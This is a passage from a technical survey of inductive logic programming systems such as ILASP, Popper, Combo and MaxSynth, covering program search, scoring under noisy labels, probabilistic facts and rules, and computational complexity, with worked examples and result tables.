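FOIL would start with `happy(A) :- tall(A)` because it covers four people, more than either of the other rules. It would then add the rule about rich people to cover ann and the rule about famous people to cover fay, for three rules in total. The rule about height is then redundant on the training examples, but it still makes predictions about new people and may be a coincidence. With Progol or Aleph, the outcome can depend on the order of the examples. Starting with bob leads to the rule about height,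 while starting with ann leads to the two-rule program.

Several learners score their rules by minimum description length (MDL), which adds the size of the rules to a penalty for their errors. But these learners choose one rule at a time, so they can miss the program with the lowest total, as Hocquette, Niskanen and colleagues explain in *Learning MDL Logic Programs from Noisy Data* (2024).

### Handing the search to a solver

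Another approach is to encode the whole problem for a general-purpose solver. ASPAL, a learner from 2011, lists every rule that the mode declarations allow. It then uses an answer set solver to find the subset with the fewest literals that covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. Because the solver chooses the rules together, it would find the two-rule program for the six happy people.

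ILASP also selects from a complete list of rules, but it learns answer set programs, which can have several answer sets. Law, Russo and Broda (2020), in *The ILASP System for Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs*, introduce it with three coins. In one observation, c1 and c3 land on heads and c2 on tails. In another, c1 and c2 land on heads and c3 on tails. Each observation is a positive example, and the learned program must have an answer set that agrees with it. ILASP returns:

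```
heads(V) :- coin(V), not tails(V).
tails(V) :- coin(V), not heads(V).
```

The rules allow each coin to land on either side, so three coins give eight answer sets. A single observation would not have led to this program, which uses six literals. The facts `heads(c1)`, `tails(c2)` and `heads(c3)` explain the first observation with only three, but no single list of facts fits both observations.

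Now suppose that, after many more flips, the user concludes that c1 never lands on tails. The user adds a negative example: no answer set may contain `tails(c1)`. ILASP keeps the two rules and adds a fact:

```
heads(c1).
```

This program has a default and an exception. Coins can normally land on either side, but c1 always lands on heads. The new fact makes `not heads(c1)` false, so the rule for tails no longer applies to c1 and four of the eight answer sets disappear. *Conflict-Driven Inductive Logic Programming* (Law, 2022) gives common-sense knowledge of this kind as one reason to learn answer set programs. The rule about birds that are not penguins has the same structure.

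The exception also shows why the covering loop fails here. Before ILASP added the fact, the program could account for an observation in which c1 lands on tails, but afterwards it could not. A learner that had set such an observation aside as covered would not detect the change.

A version called ILASP2i deals with this by keeping a list of uncovered examples. Whenever it finds a new one, it adds it to the list and learns from scratch the shortest program that covers the whole list. Law and colleagues gave it four coin observations. The empty program did not cover the first, so ILASP2i learned three facts. These did not cover the second, so it learned the two general rules, which also covered the other two observations. ILASP3 also translates each uncovered example into conditions on the program, such as including at least one rule from a certain set. Other versions of the task use comparisons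 as examples. ILASP learned from a user's choices between journeys that the user's priorities were, in order, to avoid walking through high-crime areas, to take fewer buses and to walk less.

All of these versions begin by listing every possible rule, which becomes impossible when rules can be long. In *Learning Logic Programs by Combining Programs*, Cropper and Hocquette estimate that one of their game-playing tasks has about 10¹⁵ candidate rules. FastLAS, a system related to ILASP, builds a much smaller list that is guaranteed to contain a best solution, but the 2020 version did not support recursion or predicate invention.

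### Learning from failed programs

Popper, the system that POPPI extends, generates a program, tests it, and uses any failure to rule out other programs, instead of listing the rules. In *Learning programs by learning from failures*, Cropper and Morel (2020) named it after Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that science progresses by refuting hypotheses.

To generate programs, Popper describes them to an answer set solver as sets of atoms. The rule `last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B)` becomes:

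```
head_literal(0,last,2,(0,1))
body_literal(0,tail,2,(0,2))
body_literal(0,head,2,(2,1))
```

The first number identifies the rule. The number after the predicate's name is its number of arguments, and the numbers in brackets are the variables, with 0 for A, 1 for B and 2 for C. Each answer set the solver finds is a complete program, which Popper translates into Prolog and runs on the examples. Most answer set solvers have to write out every instance of a rule before they start, which is impractical for lists and numbers, while Prolog computes only what it needs.

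Cropper and Morel illustrate the method on `last`, with `reverse` among the background predicates and only eight programs in the hypothesis space:

```
h1:  last(A,B) :- head(A,B).
h2:  last(A,B) :- head(A,B), empty(A).
h3:  last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), head(C,B).
h4:  last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), head(C,B).
h5:  last(A,B) :- head(A,B), reverse(A,C), head(C,B).
h6:  the rules of h3 and h4 together
h7:  the rule of h3, and
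     last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B).
h8:  last(A,B) :- reverse(A,C), tail(C,D), head(D,B).
     last(A,B) :- tail(A,C), reverse(C,D), head(D,B).
```

The positive examples are that "laura" ends in a and "penelope" ends in e. The negative examples are that "emma" ends in m and "james" ends in e. Popper proceeds as follows:

1. It generates h1, which returns the first letter. This program covers neither positive example, so it is too specific. Popper adds a constraint that rules out its specializations, h2 and h5.
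2. It generates h3, which returns the second letter. This happens to be right for both "laura" and "penelope", but it also gives m for "emma", so h3 is too general. A new constraint rules out its generalizations, h6 and h7.
3. It generates h4, which reverses the list and returns the first letter of the result. This program covers both positive examples and neither negative one, so Popper returns it.

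Popper tested three programs and ruled out four others without running them. In a realistic search space, one constraint can rule out a vast number of programs without the learner having to list them.

These deductions are safe because the programs contain no negation. Adding a rule or dropping a condition never removes anything a program entails, so every generalization of h3 still gives m for "emma". Likewise, a specialization of h1 entails nothing that h1 does not, so it still misses both positive examples. If a program misses a positive example and also covers a negative one, Popper rules out both its specializations and its generalizations.

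If a program covers no positive examples, Popper also rules out any larger program that contains its rules and in which the rules work independently. The original program's rules contribute nothing to the larger one, and removing them would leave a smaller program that covers the same positive examples. This pruning can discard correct programs, but never the smallest one.

Popper tries programs in order of size and guarantees an optimal solution, meaning that no program in the hypothesis space with fewer literals covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. An optimal program may not be the most accurate on new data. Cropper and Dumančić note that many learners assume that the simpler of two hypotheses with the same training error will make fewer errors on new examples, although this is false as a general law. The smallest program may also be slower than a larger one.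 To find a duplicate in a list, Metagol learned a two-rule program that compares each element with all those after it. Metaopt, which minimizes running time instead of size, learned a longer program that sorts the list and compares neighbours, and this program is much faster on long lists.

### Combining small programs

The original Popper had to generate the entire solution as one program. If there are m possible rules and a program may contain up to k of them, there are roughly mᵏ programs to consider. Cropper and Hocquette reduced this number with a system called Combo, which generates small programs and then combines them.

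Their example is a program that accepts a list if it contains 7, or 4 followed by 4, or 23 followed by 24:

```
accepts(L) :- head(L,7).
accepts(L) :- head(L,4), tail(L,T), head(T,4).
accepts(L) :- head(L,23), tail(L,T), head(T,24).
accepts(L) :- tail(L,T), accepts(T).
```

The last rule moves along the list, so that the pattern can occur anywhere. The program has four rules and 13 literals. Combo finds it by generating three smaller programs, each pairing one of the first three rules with the last. None has more than seven literals. Each covers at least one positive example and no negative ones, so Combo saves it as promising. Combo then uses an answer set solver to find the smallest combination of promising programs that covers all the positive examples. After finding one with 13 literals, it searches for a solution with at most 12, and stops when it has ruled that out. Cropper and Hocquette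 prove that this procedure returns an optimal solution whenever a solution exists.

Combo only needs to generate single-rule programs and programs whose rules depend on each other. Without recursion or predicate invention, if there are m possible rules and a program can have up to k of them, Combo generates m programs instead of mᵏ. In a simple train-classification task, a learner that lists every rule has 31,860 to choose from, while Combo chose among only 10 promising programs.

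Combining programs requires one change to how a failed program rules out others. Suppose `happy(A) :- rich(A)` covers some happy people and some unhappy ones. The original Popper would rule out all specializations of this program because they cannot cover all the happy people. But one specialization, `happy(A) :- rich(A), tall(A)`, might cover only happy people and be a useful part of a larger program, so Combo keeps it.

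Combo was at least as accurate as the original Popper on all 38 tasks tested, with the largest gains on long programs. One game required a program of 10 rules and 61 literals, which Combo learned perfectly, while Popper had found no solution after an hour. Combo did not always outperform Aleph, which scored 95% and 90% on two chess tasks where Combo scored 79% and 54%. Cropper and Hocquette attribute Combo's lower scores to the answer set solver, whose default search strategy was poor at generating candidates for these tasks.

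*Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* (2025) and Cropper and colleagues both describe combination as now a standard stage of Popper. Researchers in other fields also use Popper. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) applies it to robots that learn tasks from demonstrations, partly because Popper can learn recursive and optimal rules. *Reason Popper-ly* (2026) uses it to learn which relation results from combining two others, so as to check a language model's reasoning.

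### Recursion

Popper's solution for `last` was short because it used `reverse`. With only `head`, `tail` and `empty`, a general solution needs the two-rule recursive program from the discussion of mode declarations. The first rule handles one-element lists, and the second finds the last element of a longer list by finding the last element of its tail.

To find the last letter of "turing", the program applies the second rule five times, removing one letter each time, and then the first rule returns the remaining g. The program is correct for one-element lists, and if it is correct for lists of some length, the second rule makes it correct for lists one element longer. A learner can therefore find the program from a few short lists, and it will work on a list of a thousand elements. Recursion has the same effect on graphs, where two rules can define which points are reachable from which others,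 however many steps apart they are.

Learners that use bottom clauses have trouble finding recursive programs. The bottom clause for `last([a,n],n)` contained only `head`, `tail` and `empty`, because the background knowledge held no facts about `last`. To find the recursive rule, the learner needs a bottom clause that also contains the condition `last(D,B)`, which for this example means `last([n],n)`. It can add this condition only if the user has also supplied `last([n],n)` as a fact. Similarly, `last([e,v,a],a)` needs `last([v,a],a)`. Without these matching examples, the learner produces a separate rule for each list length.

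Cropper and Hocquette's experiments included 16 tasks that require recursion, six on graphs and ten on lists and numbers. Aleph scored between 50% and 56% on 15 of them and 74% on the other, recognizing sorted lists. Combo scored between 89% and 100% on all 16. Cropper and Hocquette acknowledge that other settings would probably improve Aleph's results, but its method requires matching examples whatever the settings.

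Popper avoids this problem because it tests the two rules together. On its own, the first rule for `last` covers only one-element lists, so it covers neither "laura" nor "penelope". Discarding every larger program that contains this rule would eliminate the recursive solution, so Popper makes an exception for programs whose rules depend on each other. It also excludes recursive programs that have no rule to stop the recursion, and sets a time limit on tests because some programs would otherwise run forever.

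Recursive programs are also harder to combine, because together they can cover examples that neither covers alone. Hocquette and colleagues give an example with three lists, [1,3], [3,0] and [3,1], and two programs:

```
h1:  accepts(L) :- head(L,1).

h2:  accepts(L) :- head(L,0).
     accepts(L) :- tail(L,T), accepts(T).
```

The program h1 accepts lists that start with 1, so it covers only [1,3]. The program h2 accepts lists that contain 0, so it covers only [3,0]. Combined, they also cover [3,1], because the recursive rule from h2 removes the 3 and the rule from h1 accepts the remaining list, [1]. The combination accepts any list that contains 0 or 1.

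If [3,1] were a negative example, each program would look safe on its own, but the combination would be wrong. Combo therefore tests recursive combinations against the negative examples again before accepting them. MaxSynth, the noise-tolerant learner that Hocquette and colleagues built on Popper, calculates the errors of a combination from the coverage of its parts. This calculation fails for recursive programs, so MaxSynth leaves them out of its combinations and must generate each one whole.

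## Learning from noisy data

Popper, as described so far, assumes that every example is correct. Suppose that bob is mistakenly labelled as happy in the lego problem. The rule `happy(A) :- lego_builder(A)` now covers both positive examples and neither negative one, so Popper would return it, while the correct rule fails because it misses bob. If dave is mislabelled instead, no combination of the six rules fits, because the only recorded fact about dave is that he is an estate agent, and any rule that covers him also covers claire, a negative example.

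Background knowledge can also be faulty. If the fact `enjoys_lego(alice)` is missing, nothing distinguishes alice from bob, even though every label is right. Other facts are uncertain, such as those about erin, to which a network assigned probabilities based on a photograph. Mislabelled examples, faulty background facts and uncertain facts are all called noise, but they need different remedies, and ILP has made the most progress on mislabelled examples.

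### The dispute over noise

Most ILP systems can learn from noisy data, including FOIL, Progol, Aleph and TILDE. Hocquette and colleagues therefore call it unfounded when critics say, as they often do, that ILP cannot handle noise. Evans and Grefenstette made this criticism in 2018, in a paper on learning rules by gradient descent, and Cucala, Grau and Motik repeated it in 2022. A covering loop makes handling noise fairly easy, because it scores one rule at a time and the score can allow for mistakes. With Aleph's default score, for example, a rule that covers 50 positive examples and 2 negative ones scores higher than a rule that covers 30 positive examples and no negative ones.

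The criticism that ILP handles noise poorly applies more to the newer systems. ASPAL, Metagol and Popper can find recursive programs of minimal size, but they look for a program that makes no errors. The version of Popper that combines small programs can return a program that misses some positive examples, but never one that covers a negative example. If someone labels a happy person as unhappy, Popper must reject the correct rule and look for narrower rules that don't cover that person.

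For some years, users usually had to choose between a system that tolerated errors and one that learned optimal recursive programs. A variant of Metagol learned from random samples of the examples and tested each result on the rest, but the user had to supply a parameter for the noise level. *Learning Logic Programs From Noisy Failures* (2021) introduced NoisyPopper, which relaxes Popper's method so that it can learn from misclassified examples. Hocquette and colleagues describe NoisyPopper and Evans and Grefenstette's learner as exceptions to this pattern, but add that both can learn only a few small rules.

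### Charging for size and errors

MaxSynth, the system that Hocquette and colleagues built, scores whole programs by minimum description length (MDL). The idea comes from communication. A sender who wants to transmit the labels of the examples can send a program, followed by a list of the examples that the program gets wrong. A longer program is worth sending only if it shortens the list by more than it adds. MaxSynth measures both parts by counting:

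$$\text{cost}(h) = \text{size}(h) + \text{fn}(h) + \text{fp}(h)$$

Here size is the number of literals, fn (false negatives) is the number of positive examples the program misses, and fp (false positives) is the number of negative examples it covers. Counting errors is only one way to measure them, and researchers disagree about which way is best for logic programs. The three terms can also have different weights.

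Suppose there are 20 positive examples. A rule with three literals covers 17 of them and one negative example. Another rule, with four literals, covers two of the three remaining positive examples and no other examples.

| Rules chosen | Literals | Positives missed | Negatives covered | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| the 3-literal rule | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| the 4-literal rule | 4 | 18 | 0 | 22 |
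| both | 7 | 1 | 1 | 9 |

MaxSynth returns the 3-literal rule alone, because the other rule adds four literals and removes only two errors. In effect, it treats the three missed examples as noise. They may be noise, but MaxSynth would make the same choice if the 4-literal rule correctly described a rare case. With ten times as many examples in the same proportions, it would return both rules, because the sum of literals and errors would be 3 + 30 + 10 = 43 for the 3-literal rule alone and 7 + 10 + 10 = 27 for the two together.

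With very few examples, the score may not favor the correct rule over the empty program. Given three positive examples, a 3-literal rule that makes no mistakes scores 3 (lower is better), and so does the empty program, which misses all three. In the lego problem, which has only one positive example, the correct rule scores 3 and the empty program scores 1, so the score favors learning nothing.

### How MaxSynth finds the cheapest program

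MaxSynth generates and tests small programs as Popper does, but keeps more of them. It saves any program without recursion or invented predicates that covers at least one positive example, even if the program also covers negative ones. To choose among the saved programs, MaxSynth uses a maximum satisfiability (MaxSAT) solver. The solver takes hard clauses, which every answer must satisfy, and weighted soft clauses, which an answer may violate. It finds the answer with the lowest total weight of violated soft clauses.

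In the encoding, the variable $p_h$ is true if program h is part of the combination, and $c_e$ is true if the combination covers example e. The hard clauses connect the two:

$$c_e \rightarrow \bigvee_{h \text{ covers } e} p_h \ \text{ for positive } e, \qquad \neg c_e \rightarrow \bigwedge_{h \text{ covers } e} \neg p_h \ \text{ for negative } e$$

A positive example can count as covered only if a chosen program covers it, and a negative example can count as uncovered only if no chosen program covers it. These implications need to run only one way, because the solver already reduces its total penalty by marking positive examples as covered and negative ones as uncovered. The soft clauses add a penalty equal to the size of each chosen program h, plus 1 for each error. For the problem with 20 positive examples, the solver would choose among the four rows of the table.

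Pruning also has to change. Popper discards every generalization of a program that covers a negative example, but with noisy labels one of those generalizations might be the cheapest program of all. MaxSynth instead compares size with the errors that a change could remove:

- If a program covers four positive examples, its specializations cover at most those four. A specialization with five or more literals costs more than it saves, so MaxSynth discards it.
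- If a program covers 15 negative examples, its generalizations cover at least those 15. With 20 positive examples in the data, a generalization with six or more literals costs at least 21, which is more than the empty program.
- If a program covers one negative example, specializing it can remove at most that one error, so MaxSynth discards any specialization that is more than one literal longer.

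Hocquette and colleagues prove that these constraints never remove an optimal program. The constraints are weaker than Popper's but still rule out many programs. In a small game called minimal decay, with 10% of the labels wrong, they reduced the number of programs tested from 21,025 to 136 and the running time from 109 seconds to 2.

### Accuracy as the noise increases

To test MaxSynth, Hocquette and colleagues flipped the labels of randomly chosen training examples, gave each system 20 minutes and measured accuracy on new examples. Four of their tasks show the range of results (all figures are percentages):

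| Task | Labels flipped | MaxSynth | Popper | Aleph | NoisyPopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 |
| | 10 | 100 | 63 | 73 | 63 |
| | 20 | 100 | 59 | 50 | 64 |
| Zendo, two-rule puzzle | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| | 10 | 100 | 64 | 65 | 82 |
| | 20 | 100 | 58 | 60 | 82 |
| Drop the first k elements | 0 | 100 | 100 | 55 | 53 |
| | 10 | 100 | 54 | 50 | 55 |
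| | 20 | 100 | 54 | 50 | 55 |
| Minimal decay | 0 | 75 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| | 10 | 65 | 76 | 85 | 75 |
| | 20 | 58 | 68 | 73 | 70 |

MaxSynth was significantly more accurate than Popper on 25 of the 42 combinations of task and noise level, and significantly less accurate on 4. With 30% of the labels flipped, MaxSynth scored over 90% on rock, paper, scissors, while Popper and Aleph scored below 55%. NoisyPopper's accuracy hardly changed with noise, but it was often low, and the system ran out of time on 41 of the 42 combinations.

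Some of Aleph's low scores also reflect running time. For example, it reached the time limit on rock, paper, scissors with 20% noise. But it finished the Zendo puzzle in about four minutes and still scored only 60%, apparently because its default scoring function ignores program size, which lets it add rules that fit the errors. Other settings might have helped. Running time was also a problem for MaxSynth on the recursive list tasks. With noisy labels, it returned a perfect program for dropping the first k elements but could not prove within 20 minutes that the program was optimal.

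Minimal decay shows that minimising the MDL score can reduce accuracy even when the data are clean. The correct program has 11 literals and makes no errors, so it scores 11. MaxSynth chose a program with five literals that misses two positive examples, because its score of 7 is lower. This treated two correct examples as noise, and accuracy on new examples fell to 75%.

Random flips are also the easiest kind of label noise for this method. No short rule describes them, so listing them as errors is shorter than adding rules to fit them. If an annotator mislabelled every blue cone, a short rule could describe the mistakes, and MaxSynth might well learn it. MaxSynth's advantage was smaller on four real datasets about drugs for Alzheimer's disease, whose noise levels are unknown. It scored between 63% and 76% and beat Aleph on three of them, but on the fourth, which concerns toxicity, Aleph scored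 83% and MaxSynth 74%.

### Pricing examples separately

ILASP, which learns answer set programs, used a similar score several years earlier. *Inductive Learning of Answer Set Programs from Noisy Examples* (Law, Russo and Broda, 2018) gives each example a penalty that is either a positive whole number or infinite. A program's score is its length plus the penalties of the examples it fails to cover, and lower scores are better. The program must cover every example that has an infinite penalty.

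Separate penalties are useful when the important examples are rare. In one dataset, annotators had marked which people in a video were meeting, and the task was to learn when meetings start and end from 24,530 pairs of consecutive moments. The set of people meeting changed in only 22 of those pairs. Law and colleagues gave each of the 22 a penalty of 100. With a penalty of 1 each, ILASP would probably have treated them as noise and learned nothing.

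The researchers compared ILASP with OLED, a system designed for this kind of task, using the F1 score, which combines the share of a program's positive predictions that are right with the share of true cases that it finds. ILASP scored 0.842 and OLED 0.792, but ILASP took 576 seconds and OLED 107. ILASP also needed a restricted hypothesis space, so the researchers ruled out combinations that make no sense, such as two people being both close together and far apart, which left 3,370 possible rules.

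Law and colleagues attribute ILASP's advantage to finding an optimal program instead of an approximate one. Their experiments on splitting sentences into phrases support this. ILASP scored higher on all ten tasks than Inspire, a system that approximates the best program. When the number of training examples rose from 100 to 500, Inspire's score fell on four of the five datasets, while ILASP's rose on four. Law and colleagues suggest that Inspire's scores fell because its programs got further from the optimum as the problem grew.

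Law and colleagues also measured how well ILASP tolerated noise. In one experiment it learned what makes a graph Hamiltonian, meaning that a route can visit every point once and return to its start. Given enough examples, its accuracy averaged well over 90% with 20% of the labels wrong. In another experiment it learned preferences between journeys, with similar accuracy at 20% noise and just under 80% at 40%. They ran the 40% test because they wanted to see ILASP fail. If its accuracy had stayed high at every noise level, the reason might have been that the hypothesis space contained no inaccurate programs.

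Noise also slows the search. When every example is correct, a single uncovered example rules out a program. When examples have penalties, the learner can leave that example uncovered and accept its penalty, so it may need to collect many similar examples before their combined penalties justify another rule. ILASP3 shortens this process by working out which other examples must also be uncovered whenever a given one is, and adding up their penalties at once.

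### Few examples, or only positive ones

The MDL score has another weakness besides its trouble with small datasets. If all the examples are positive, the cheapest program is one that declares everything true, since it has a single literal and makes no errors. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules Using Minimum Message Length*, address both problems by calculating the length of the message in bits instead of counting literals and errors:

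$$C(h,E) = -\log_2 P(h) - \log_2 P(E \mid h)$$

The first term is the length of the program. It depends on a prior probability, which gives shorter codes to general predicates (those that appear in many facts) than to rare ones. The second term is the length of the examples when encoded for a receiver who already has the program. It includes the code that specifies which examples occurred, which is longer for programs that imply too much.

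For example, a learner might be given 2, 3, 5 and 7 as positive examples from the numbers 0 to 9, with no negative examples. If its program accepts all ten numbers, the message must also specify which four occurred. There are 210 possibilities, so this takes log₂ 210, or about 7.7 bits. The program `f(X) :- prime(X)` covers exactly those four numbers, so this part of the message takes no bits. Mentioning `prime` adds less than 2 bits if the background facts list the four primes, five even numbers and five odd numbers, so the rule about primes gives the shorter message. MaxSynth would instead prefer the program that accepts everything, because it scores that program 1 and the rule about primes 2, and lower scores are better.

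Sharma and colleagues compared the two scores mostly by generating 10,000 random programs for each task and selecting the program each score ranked highest. They found no significant difference on 30 ordinary tasks, or when they added noise to between 10% and 50% of the examples. The new score did better when examples were scarce or imbalanced. With a single training example, it was 6.8 percentage points more accurate on average. In a separate test with an actual search procedure, it gained 9.2 points when all the examples were positive and 25.9 when all were negative.

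The message-length score thus improves results on small and unbalanced datasets rather than on noisy ones. It is also harder to use. The user has to choose some of the priors, the score applies only to programs without recursion, and nobody has yet found pruning constraints for it like those of MaxSynth. The search relies on an approximation and is not guaranteed to find the best program.

### Which score to use

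Until recently, researchers could not easily tell whether a score was good in itself or merely suited the search that used it. Hocquette and Cropper (2026) removed this difficulty in *An Empirical Comparison of Cost Functions in Inductive Logic Programming* by running Popper without a time limit until it found a provably optimal program for each score. They compared seven scores on more than 1,000 tasks from 25 domains, including games, chemistry and image puzzles.

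Three of the scores weight all errors equally. One minimizes the total number of errors, another also breaks ties by choosing the smaller program, and the third is MDL. The other four minimize one type of error first, either missed positive examples or wrongly covered negative ones, and then the other, with or without program size as a tie-breaker.

No score was best in every domain. Minimizing errors and then size came first, or tied for first, in 15 of the 25 domains, and MDL did so in 10. Average accuracy was 88% for minimizing errors alone, 87% for errors and then size, and 83% for MDL. But which score was best depended strongly on the number of positive examples. With fewer than 100, the best scores were those that gave priority to avoiding missed positive examples. With more than 100, MDL was the best.

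The same pattern appears in the noisy domains. MDL did best on the Alzheimer's data and on three datasets about cancer-causing substances, all with a fair number of examples, about half of them positive. Other scores did better where positive examples were few or hard to compress. On a dataset about a university department, the program with the fewest errors had five literals and covered five positive training examples and two negative ones. That program adds 5 + 2 = 7 to the MDL total and removes only 5, so it scores worse than the empty program. Scores that rank programs first by false positives did badly on noisy data, because the empty program has none and therefore ranks above any program with even one.

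Simply minimizing errors did surprisingly well on noisy data, given that it usually leads to overfitting. The language bias may partly explain this. It limited the rules in every task, so Popper could not learn a special rule for each wrong label. Hocquette and Cropper note that their results depend on the bias and leave its effect to future work.

The comparison also tested the belief that smaller programs generalize better. When Popper used size to break ties between programs with equally few errors, accuracy fell by 4 points on the Alzheimer's data and rose by 1 on Zendo. When it first minimized missed positive examples, preferring smaller programs lowered accuracy by 8 points on facts about sport gathered from the web and raised it by 3 on text editing. The effect of size was statistically significant on artificial datasets but not on real ones. People who design artificial puzzles usually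 start from a short rule, so preferring small programs suits those puzzles. The preference also helps with recursive programs, which tend to be compact. Hocquette and Cropper recommend trying both total errors and MDL when there are many positive examples, and both total errors and missed positives when there are few.

### When the background is wrong

These scores all count errors in the examples, not in the background knowledge. A wrong label adds at most one error to the correct program's count, but a wrong background fact can add many because any number of examples may depend on it.

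Suppose that ten towns lie along a one-way road, with a fact for each of the nine links between neighbours. A learner has to define which towns are reachable from which, given the 45 reachable pairs as positive examples. If the link between the fifth and sixth towns is missing from the record, the correct program cannot derive a route from any of the first five towns to any of the last five. It therefore misses 25 of the 45 examples, although every label is right and only one fact is missing. Adding that fact to the program would fix the problem, but the learner would have to find it among the 82 links that are not on record, and in a large graph there would be millions.

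Missing facts also distort the choice between rules. If each fact has a 10% chance of being absent, independently of the others, a correct rule with one condition still covers 90% of its cases, but a correct rule with four conditions covers only about 66%. The longer rule therefore makes more errors on the data, and the learner may choose a shorter, less accurate one. Rules with negation, such as the one about birds that are not penguins, can instead cover too many cases.

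A learner that tolerates only wrong labels can handle some missing links by ignoring the affected examples. But the errors from a missing link are concentrated in the examples that share it, so they can look like a real exception to the rule. Rule miners need their own measures for knowledge graphs, where missing facts are normal.

### Facts and rules with probabilities

If the source of the facts can report how sure it is, the learner has more to work with. ProbLog, the probabilistic version of Prolog that DeepProbLog builds on, writes a probability in front of a fact:

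```
0.9::lego_builder(erin).
0.8::enjoys_lego(erin).
0.5::well_paid(erin).

happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), enjoys_lego(A).
happy(A) :- lego_builder(A), well_paid(A).
```

Each uncertain fact is either true or false, independently of the others, so three facts give eight possible worlds. The probability of `happy(erin)` is the total probability of the worlds in which the program entails it. The first rule alone gives 0.72, as before, and the second alone gives 0.45. The two rules are not independent, because both need erin to build lego for a living. The probability that at least one succeeds is therefore 0.9 × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.81. Treating them as independent would give 1 − 0.28 × 0.55, or about 0.85, which is too high.

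Rules can have probabilities too. In an example from Sharma and colleagues, an unknown property f holds for 2 and 5 but not for 3. After a small simplification, the learned program is:

```
0.88::f(X) :- prime(X).
0.14::f(X) :- not prime(X).
```

A prime number has the property with probability 0.88, and any other number has it with probability 0.14. Only two of the three primes in the examples had the property, but the first probability is higher than two-thirds because the method starts by expecting rules to be accurate, and three examples change that expectation only a little. Unlike an ordinary logic program, a program of this form can represent how reliable its rules are.

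Learning such programs from scratch takes a lot of computation because the work multiplies. The learner has as many possible sets of rules to search as before, and must also find good probabilities for each set. To judge any choice of probabilities, it has to calculate how likely the program makes each example. With 20 uncertain facts there are more than a million possible worlds, although software can often avoid checking each one. Adding a rule can also change the best probabilities for the rules already chosen, as the shared condition in the lego program suggests. Pruning becomes less effective too, because a rule that gives a negative example a probability of 0.3 has not clearly failed, so the learner cannot safely discard its generalizations.

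Most systems therefore simplify the problem. Some take the rules as given and learn only the probabilities. ProbFOIL learns both, but adds rules greedily, as FOIL does. Sharma and colleagues use only two probabilities for the whole program, one for the cases it covers and one for the rest, and calculate both directly from the number of errors.

In *Towards Probabilistic Inductive Logic Programming with Neurosymbolic Inference and Relaxation*, Hillerström and Burghouts (2024) allow probabilities on background facts but not on the learned rules. They note that many ILP methods cannot use probabilistic facts, which typically come from sensors or neural networks. With an ordinary learner, the user has to round each probability to true or false, so a fact at 0.51 counts as much as one at 0.99, and a fact at 0.49 is dropped. Their system, Propper, instead calculates the probability of each example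 and scores programs by cross-entropy. If a program gives an example probability p, the penalty is −ln p for a positive example and −ln(1 − p) for a negative one. With only the first lego rule, erin is happy with probability 0.72, so the penalty is 0.33 if erin really is happy and 1.27 if not.

Propper also relaxes the constraints that rule out programs after a failure, since a wrong background fact can make a correct program fail on an example. This lets it learn from facts that are flawed as well as uncertain, but it still depends on the probabilities being well calibrated. If a network assigns a probability of 0.99 to a false fact, and the correct rule then gives a negative example a probability of 0.99, the penalty is 4.6, as much as the rule's total penalty on 14 positive examples like erin. A few confident mistakes can therefore outweigh many correct predictions.

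## What the search costs and how far it scales

Learners that tolerate noise discard fewer programs after each failure, so they have more left to test. Whether the extra testing is feasible depends on the size of the task, and a task can be large in several ways. It may have 20,000 examples and a one-line solution, or six examples and a solution of 60 literals, and a learner that can solve one of these may fail on the other.

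### What can grow

The total work is roughly the number of candidate rules multiplied by the work needed to test each one. The number of rules grows fastest with their length. The vocabulary of eight relations that gave 3,183,545 rules has 92 possible conditions when a rule may use four variables. There are 125,580 ways to choose three of these and about 713 million ways to choose six. With six variables there are 198 conditions, and about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose ten. Doubling the vocabulary gives about eight times as many rules with three conditions, but over 1,000 times as many with ten.

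The cost of a test depends on how many ways there are to fill in the variables. A rule with four variables over 1,000 constants has 1,000⁴, or 10¹², possible instances. At a million per second, checking them all would take more than 11 days. Prolog can usually avoid this by following the facts:

```
great_grandparent(A,D) :- parent(A,B), parent(B,C), parent(C,D).
```

If everyone has two children, Prolog finds one person's great-grandchildren by looking up 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 facts, so doing this for 1,000 people takes 14,000 lookups.

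| What grows | Number of candidate rules | Cost of testing one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions per rule | grows exponentially | can grow exponentially |
| Variables per rule | more possible conditions | each variable multiplies the possible instances by the number of constants |
| Relations | multiplies the total, especially for long rules | no change |
| Examples | no change | grows in proportion |
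| Background facts about the same relations | no change | grows with the number of facts that match each condition |
| Constants or numbers that rules may mention | a new set of conditions for each value | little change |

The number of rules in a program also matters, but mainly for learners that generate whole programs, such as the original Popper. Combo avoids most of this extra search unless the rules depend on each other.

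### Worst cases

Even a single test can be extremely hard. Suppose the background knowledge consists of six facts, which list every pair of different colours from red, green and blue. A rule can then describe a map, with one variable for each region and one condition for each border:

```
colourable :- differ(A,B), differ(B,C), differ(A,C), differ(C,D).
```

The body holds if three colours are enough to give neighbouring regions different colours. Three are enough here, but a map with 50 regions has 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, possible colourings, and no known method settles every such question quickly. Testing θ-subsumption, the usual check that one rule is more general than another, is hard for the same reason. *Symmetry breaking for inductive logic programming* notes that this test is NP-complete in general. A method that was fast in every case would also give fast methods for thousands of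 other problems for which none is known.

Finding a rule is harder than testing one. In 1997 Gottlob, Leone and Scarcello studied how hard it is to decide whether some rule up to a given length covers all the positive examples and none of the negative ones. They proved the problem complete for Σ₂ᴾ, a class that computer scientists believe is harder than NP. Roughly, a learner that could test any rule instantly would still face a hard search for the right one.

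William Cohen proved in 1995 that learning several kinds of recursive program, including those with an unlimited number of recursive rules, is as hard as breaking certain codes. Cohen also considered programs with one recursive rule and one non-recursive rule, such as the usual program for finding the last element of a list. Learning these in general is as hard as learning arbitrary "or" combinations of "and" conditions, for which nobody then knew an efficient method.

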